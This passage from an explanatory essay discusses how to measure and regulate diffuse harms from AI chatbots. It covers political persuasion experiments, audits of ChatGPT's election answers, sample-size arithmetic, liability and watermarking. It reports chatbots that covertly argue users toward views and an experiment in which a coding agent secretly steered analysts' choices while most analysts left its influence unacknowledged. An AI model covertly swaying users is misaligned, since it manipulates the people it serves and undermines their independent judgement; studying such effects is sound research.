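After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users sit through an argument.

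The result is reassuring about one kind of persuasion. Most people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the participants probably saw the hidden arguments only occasionally. A subject that comes up every day, such as health or money, could give a chatbot many more chances to persuade people. A one-point effect could also matter in a close election. If 50 million voters used such a chatbot, one point would be 500,000 people.

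National opinion polls could miss even a large effect of this kind. The experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. If it had moved 500,000 people each way, the national average would have stayed the same.

### Measuring what ordinary chatbots tell voters

The experiment used a deliberately invented persuasive chatbot, so it doesn't show how slanted real products are. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a way to measure slant in ChatGPT's answers without OpenAI's logs. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 volunteers in five states installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a set of political questions through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and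 twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then scored each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told which answers were personalised.

ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the researchers asked each question twice under the same setting so that they could subtract this ordinary variation from the difference that memory made. They found that personalisation moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point on the scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

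CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a repeat of the exercise with 167 users about a week after the election. ChatGPT picked a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of these favoured Democrats. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, but afterwards none did. The post-election questions were in the past tense, which may explain some of the change.

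These preliminary audits tie a slant to one operator's product, which surveys of voters can't do. But they measure a product's answers to set questions, not how those answers affect anyone's vote. A slant of a tenth of a point is also far milder than the deliberate arguments in the eight-week experiment, so its effect on opinion could easily be well below one percentage point.

### Why nobody can find one operator's share

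Suppose all AI systems together have shifted support for a policy by one point, from 50% to 51%, and a researcher wants to detect this by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. The number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the starting level of support, 0.5, and *d* is the shift, 0.01. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size (its *power*). The study needs about 39,000 people per group, which is a very large survey, but a government could pay for it.

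If one operator caused a tenth of the shift, or 0.1 points, detecting its effect would take 100 times as many people, or about 3.9 million per group, because the formula divides by the square of the shift. Interviewing everyone in both groups for five minutes each would take 650,000 hours.

Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by recording participants' views beforehand, which removes much of the variation between people. Velez and colleagues needed this added precision. If they divided their participants equally, each group had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of yes-or-no answers would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect was small than that it was exactly one point. Even with better measurements, detecting one operator's share, a tenth of the effect, takes 100 times as many people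 as detecting the whole effect.

A survey of millions of people could show that one company's customers think differently from everyone else, but not whether its chatbot caused the difference. They may have chosen that chatbot because of their age, job or politics. Many also use other chatbots, or hear chatbots' arguments from friends. To separate these influences, researchers would have to assign people to products at random and keep the groups apart, which is practical for a few thousand paid volunteers but not for a country.

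### What operators can still contribute

Operators can't report these harms, but they can supply some of the data for measuring them, the simplest being usage figures. Anthropic publishes an index that gives the share of queries to its Claude models that relate to each kind of task, and classifies whether users hand the task over or work on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this index to distinguish AI that replaces work from AI that assists it. Without the index, they would have known which jobs AI could do but not how people were using AI.

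One operator's index covers only its own users. The version behind the study's main results also left out business customers that connect to Claude through their own software, and these customers may automate the most. If every large operator published usage by task and country in the same format, economists could check whether youth hiring fell most in the places and occupations where people actually delegated work to AI. The data might also help explain why the Canadian results differ from the American ones.

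Operators could also run experiments too large for anyone else to run. The two groups of 3.9 million people each would together be less than 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. OpenAI could give one group a version that always presents the case against its own suggestion, then ask both groups the same question. If only one user in 20 answered, OpenAI would have to include about 156 million people. The experiment could measure the effect of that feature, but not the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. To measure that, OpenAI would have to shut some people out, and they could go to a competitor. A company should also ask users before it experiments on their political opinions.

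Some questions need far fewer people because the effects are large. In 2026 Anthropic studied conversations that may weaken users' own judgement. A log can record that somebody let Claude make a decision, but not what that person would have decided alone. According to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, another Anthropic study addressed this with an experiment. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to assess a fictional farm cooperative's advice programme. They made four choices about method, each between two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for.

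The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin toss determined which option the agent recommended, so about 50% of choices would have matched if the agent had had no influence. When the agent argued against an analyst's initial preference, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. Although 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% acknowledged doing so.

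Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, so the influence may be weaker in ordinary work. Still, the experiment suggests how reasonable advice could cause diffuse harm. Each option was defensible, and no reviewer would have found an error in any one analysis. If thousands of analysts used a model with the same leaning, their studies could all tilt the same way, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

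### How far to trust an operator's own study

An operator that studies whether its product harms society has an interest in the answer. Selective publication is probably a bigger worry than falsified data. If a company runs ten experiments, finds harm in three, and publishes only the other seven, the overall picture will be wrong even if every published figure is accurate. The company also chooses what to study, and it may prefer to measure how many people its product helps.

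Companies sometimes publish results that go against their own interests. Anthropic gained little commercially from showing that its agents could sway professionals without the professionals noticing, so that finding is easier to believe than a reassuring one would be. The finding that hidden persuasion has a small effect is more convincing because it came from university researchers using their own chatbot. If an AI company had announced it, readers would have had good reason to ask how many other versions the company had tried.

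Operators can collect evidence that nobody else can, so it would be better to set conditions on their research than to refuse it altogether. An operator would publicly register its question, the outcome it will measure and its method of analysis before collecting any data, and commit to publishing whatever it finds. Outside researchers could then analyse the results. Operators could also agree on common definitions for usage figures, so that no company could make its product look less disruptive by classifying more of its use as assistance.

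### Dividing responsibility by market share

Governments can act on a diffuse harm even if nobody can establish which company caused it. Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the law should regulate the technology itself instead of concentrating on particular uses, because AI's risks are society-wide. They favour oversight before release, along with legislation and lawsuits. A victim who sues must usually identify who did the damage, but American courts have sometimes relaxed this rule.

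The best-known example concerns DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later and could no longer find out which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, allowed them to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the plaintiff's mother took.

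Suppose a court finds that three chatbots with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market caused $100 million in damage. If the damages were divided by market share, the companies would pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. But DES pills were about equally dangerous because companies made them to the same formula, while one chatbot may be much more dangerous than another. Dividing the damages by market share would make a careful company pay at the same rate as a careless one.

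A court could adjust each company's share of the damages using independent tests of how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. Say the first and third chatbots do so 1% of the time and the second does so 3% of the time. Multiplying their market shares of 50%, 30% and 20% by these rates gives 50, 90 and 20, for a total of 160. The second company would then pay 90/160 of the $100 million in damages, or about $56 million, while the first and third would pay about $31 million and $13 million. The court would still have to decide whether to measure the market by users, conversations or revenue, and what to do about downloaded models that nobody sells.

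Market-share responsibility also helps only with the problem of identifying which company caused a harm. The DES daughters knew that a particular drug had made them ill, but not which manufacturer had made it. A young person who can't find work usually can't show that AI was the reason, and dividing responsibility among AI companies doesn't help with that.

### Marking outputs at the source

Operators could also make some harms easier to trace by attaching a provenance mark to everything their systems produce. For an image, this can be a signed record in the file naming the tool that made it. For text, the mark can be in the choice of words. In one method Liang and colleagues describe, software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the model more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the mark, but someone who knows the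 rule can detect it by counting the green words.

For example, if the lists are equally long, about half the words in unmarked text will be green. A 200-word unmarked text would have about 100 green words, give or take seven. A marked text with 140 has 40 more than expected, nearly six times the typical variation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If each operator used its own secret rule, researchers could estimate how much of a collection came from each company, which they can't do with the mixture method.

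The EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated content detectable in this way. But unlike the mixture method, text marks need the operator's cooperation. Somebody running a downloaded model can turn the marking off, and rewriting a marked text can remove the signal. Short texts contain too few words for a reliable count. A mark also identifies a text's origin but not its effects, so it would help much more with measuring invented references than job losses.

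### Charging every operator for the total

In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a way to control water pollution from farms when nobody can measure each farm's share. The regulator measures the total in the river and compares it with a target. Each polluter then pays for the *whole* excess:

charge to each polluter = damage per unit × (measured total − target)

If the total falls below the target, the charge becomes a payment to the polluters.

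For AI, the total might be the number of invented references in new scientific papers. Suppose three operators' chatbots together produce 150,000 a year, the target is 100,000, and each invented reference does $10 of damage by wasting readers' time. Each operator then pays $10 for each of the 50,000 references above the target, or $500,000.

One of the three operators can prevent 10,000 invented references by spending $60,000 on software that checks whether a cited paper exists. The total would fall to 140,000, and the operator's charge would fall by $100,000 to $400,000, which is more than the software costs. If the three operators had instead split a single $500,000 bill equally, the software would have saved this operator only about $33,000, and it would not have bought it. Charging each operator for the total gives it the full benefit of its own improvement, and the regulator doesn't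 need to know how many invented references each one produced.

This can be criticized as unfair. Suppose the smallest operator produced only 1,000 of the 150,000 references. It pays $500,000, the same as the others, and would save only $10,000 by eliminating all of its references. If a careless competitor adds 20,000 more, the small operator's bill rises by $200,000 although it did nothing wrong. It might have to close, leaving the market to the companies that caused the problem. The three operators also pay a total of $1.5 million for $500,000 of excess damage.

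In theory, the regulator could give each operator a fixed refund without weakening the incentive, because the refund wouldn't depend on what the operator did. But to set fair refunds, the regulator would need to know roughly how much each operator contributed to the harm, and it lacks that information.

A more practical remedy would be to exempt operators that let an auditor measure their own output. The small operator could show that it produced 1,000 references and pay $10,000 instead of $500,000, so it would have a strong reason to open its records. This could work for invented references, which an auditor can find by testing the chatbot. An auditor couldn't measure one chatbot's effect on public opinion in the same way, and a regulator would have trouble setting the charge because the estimate of the total would be too uncertain.
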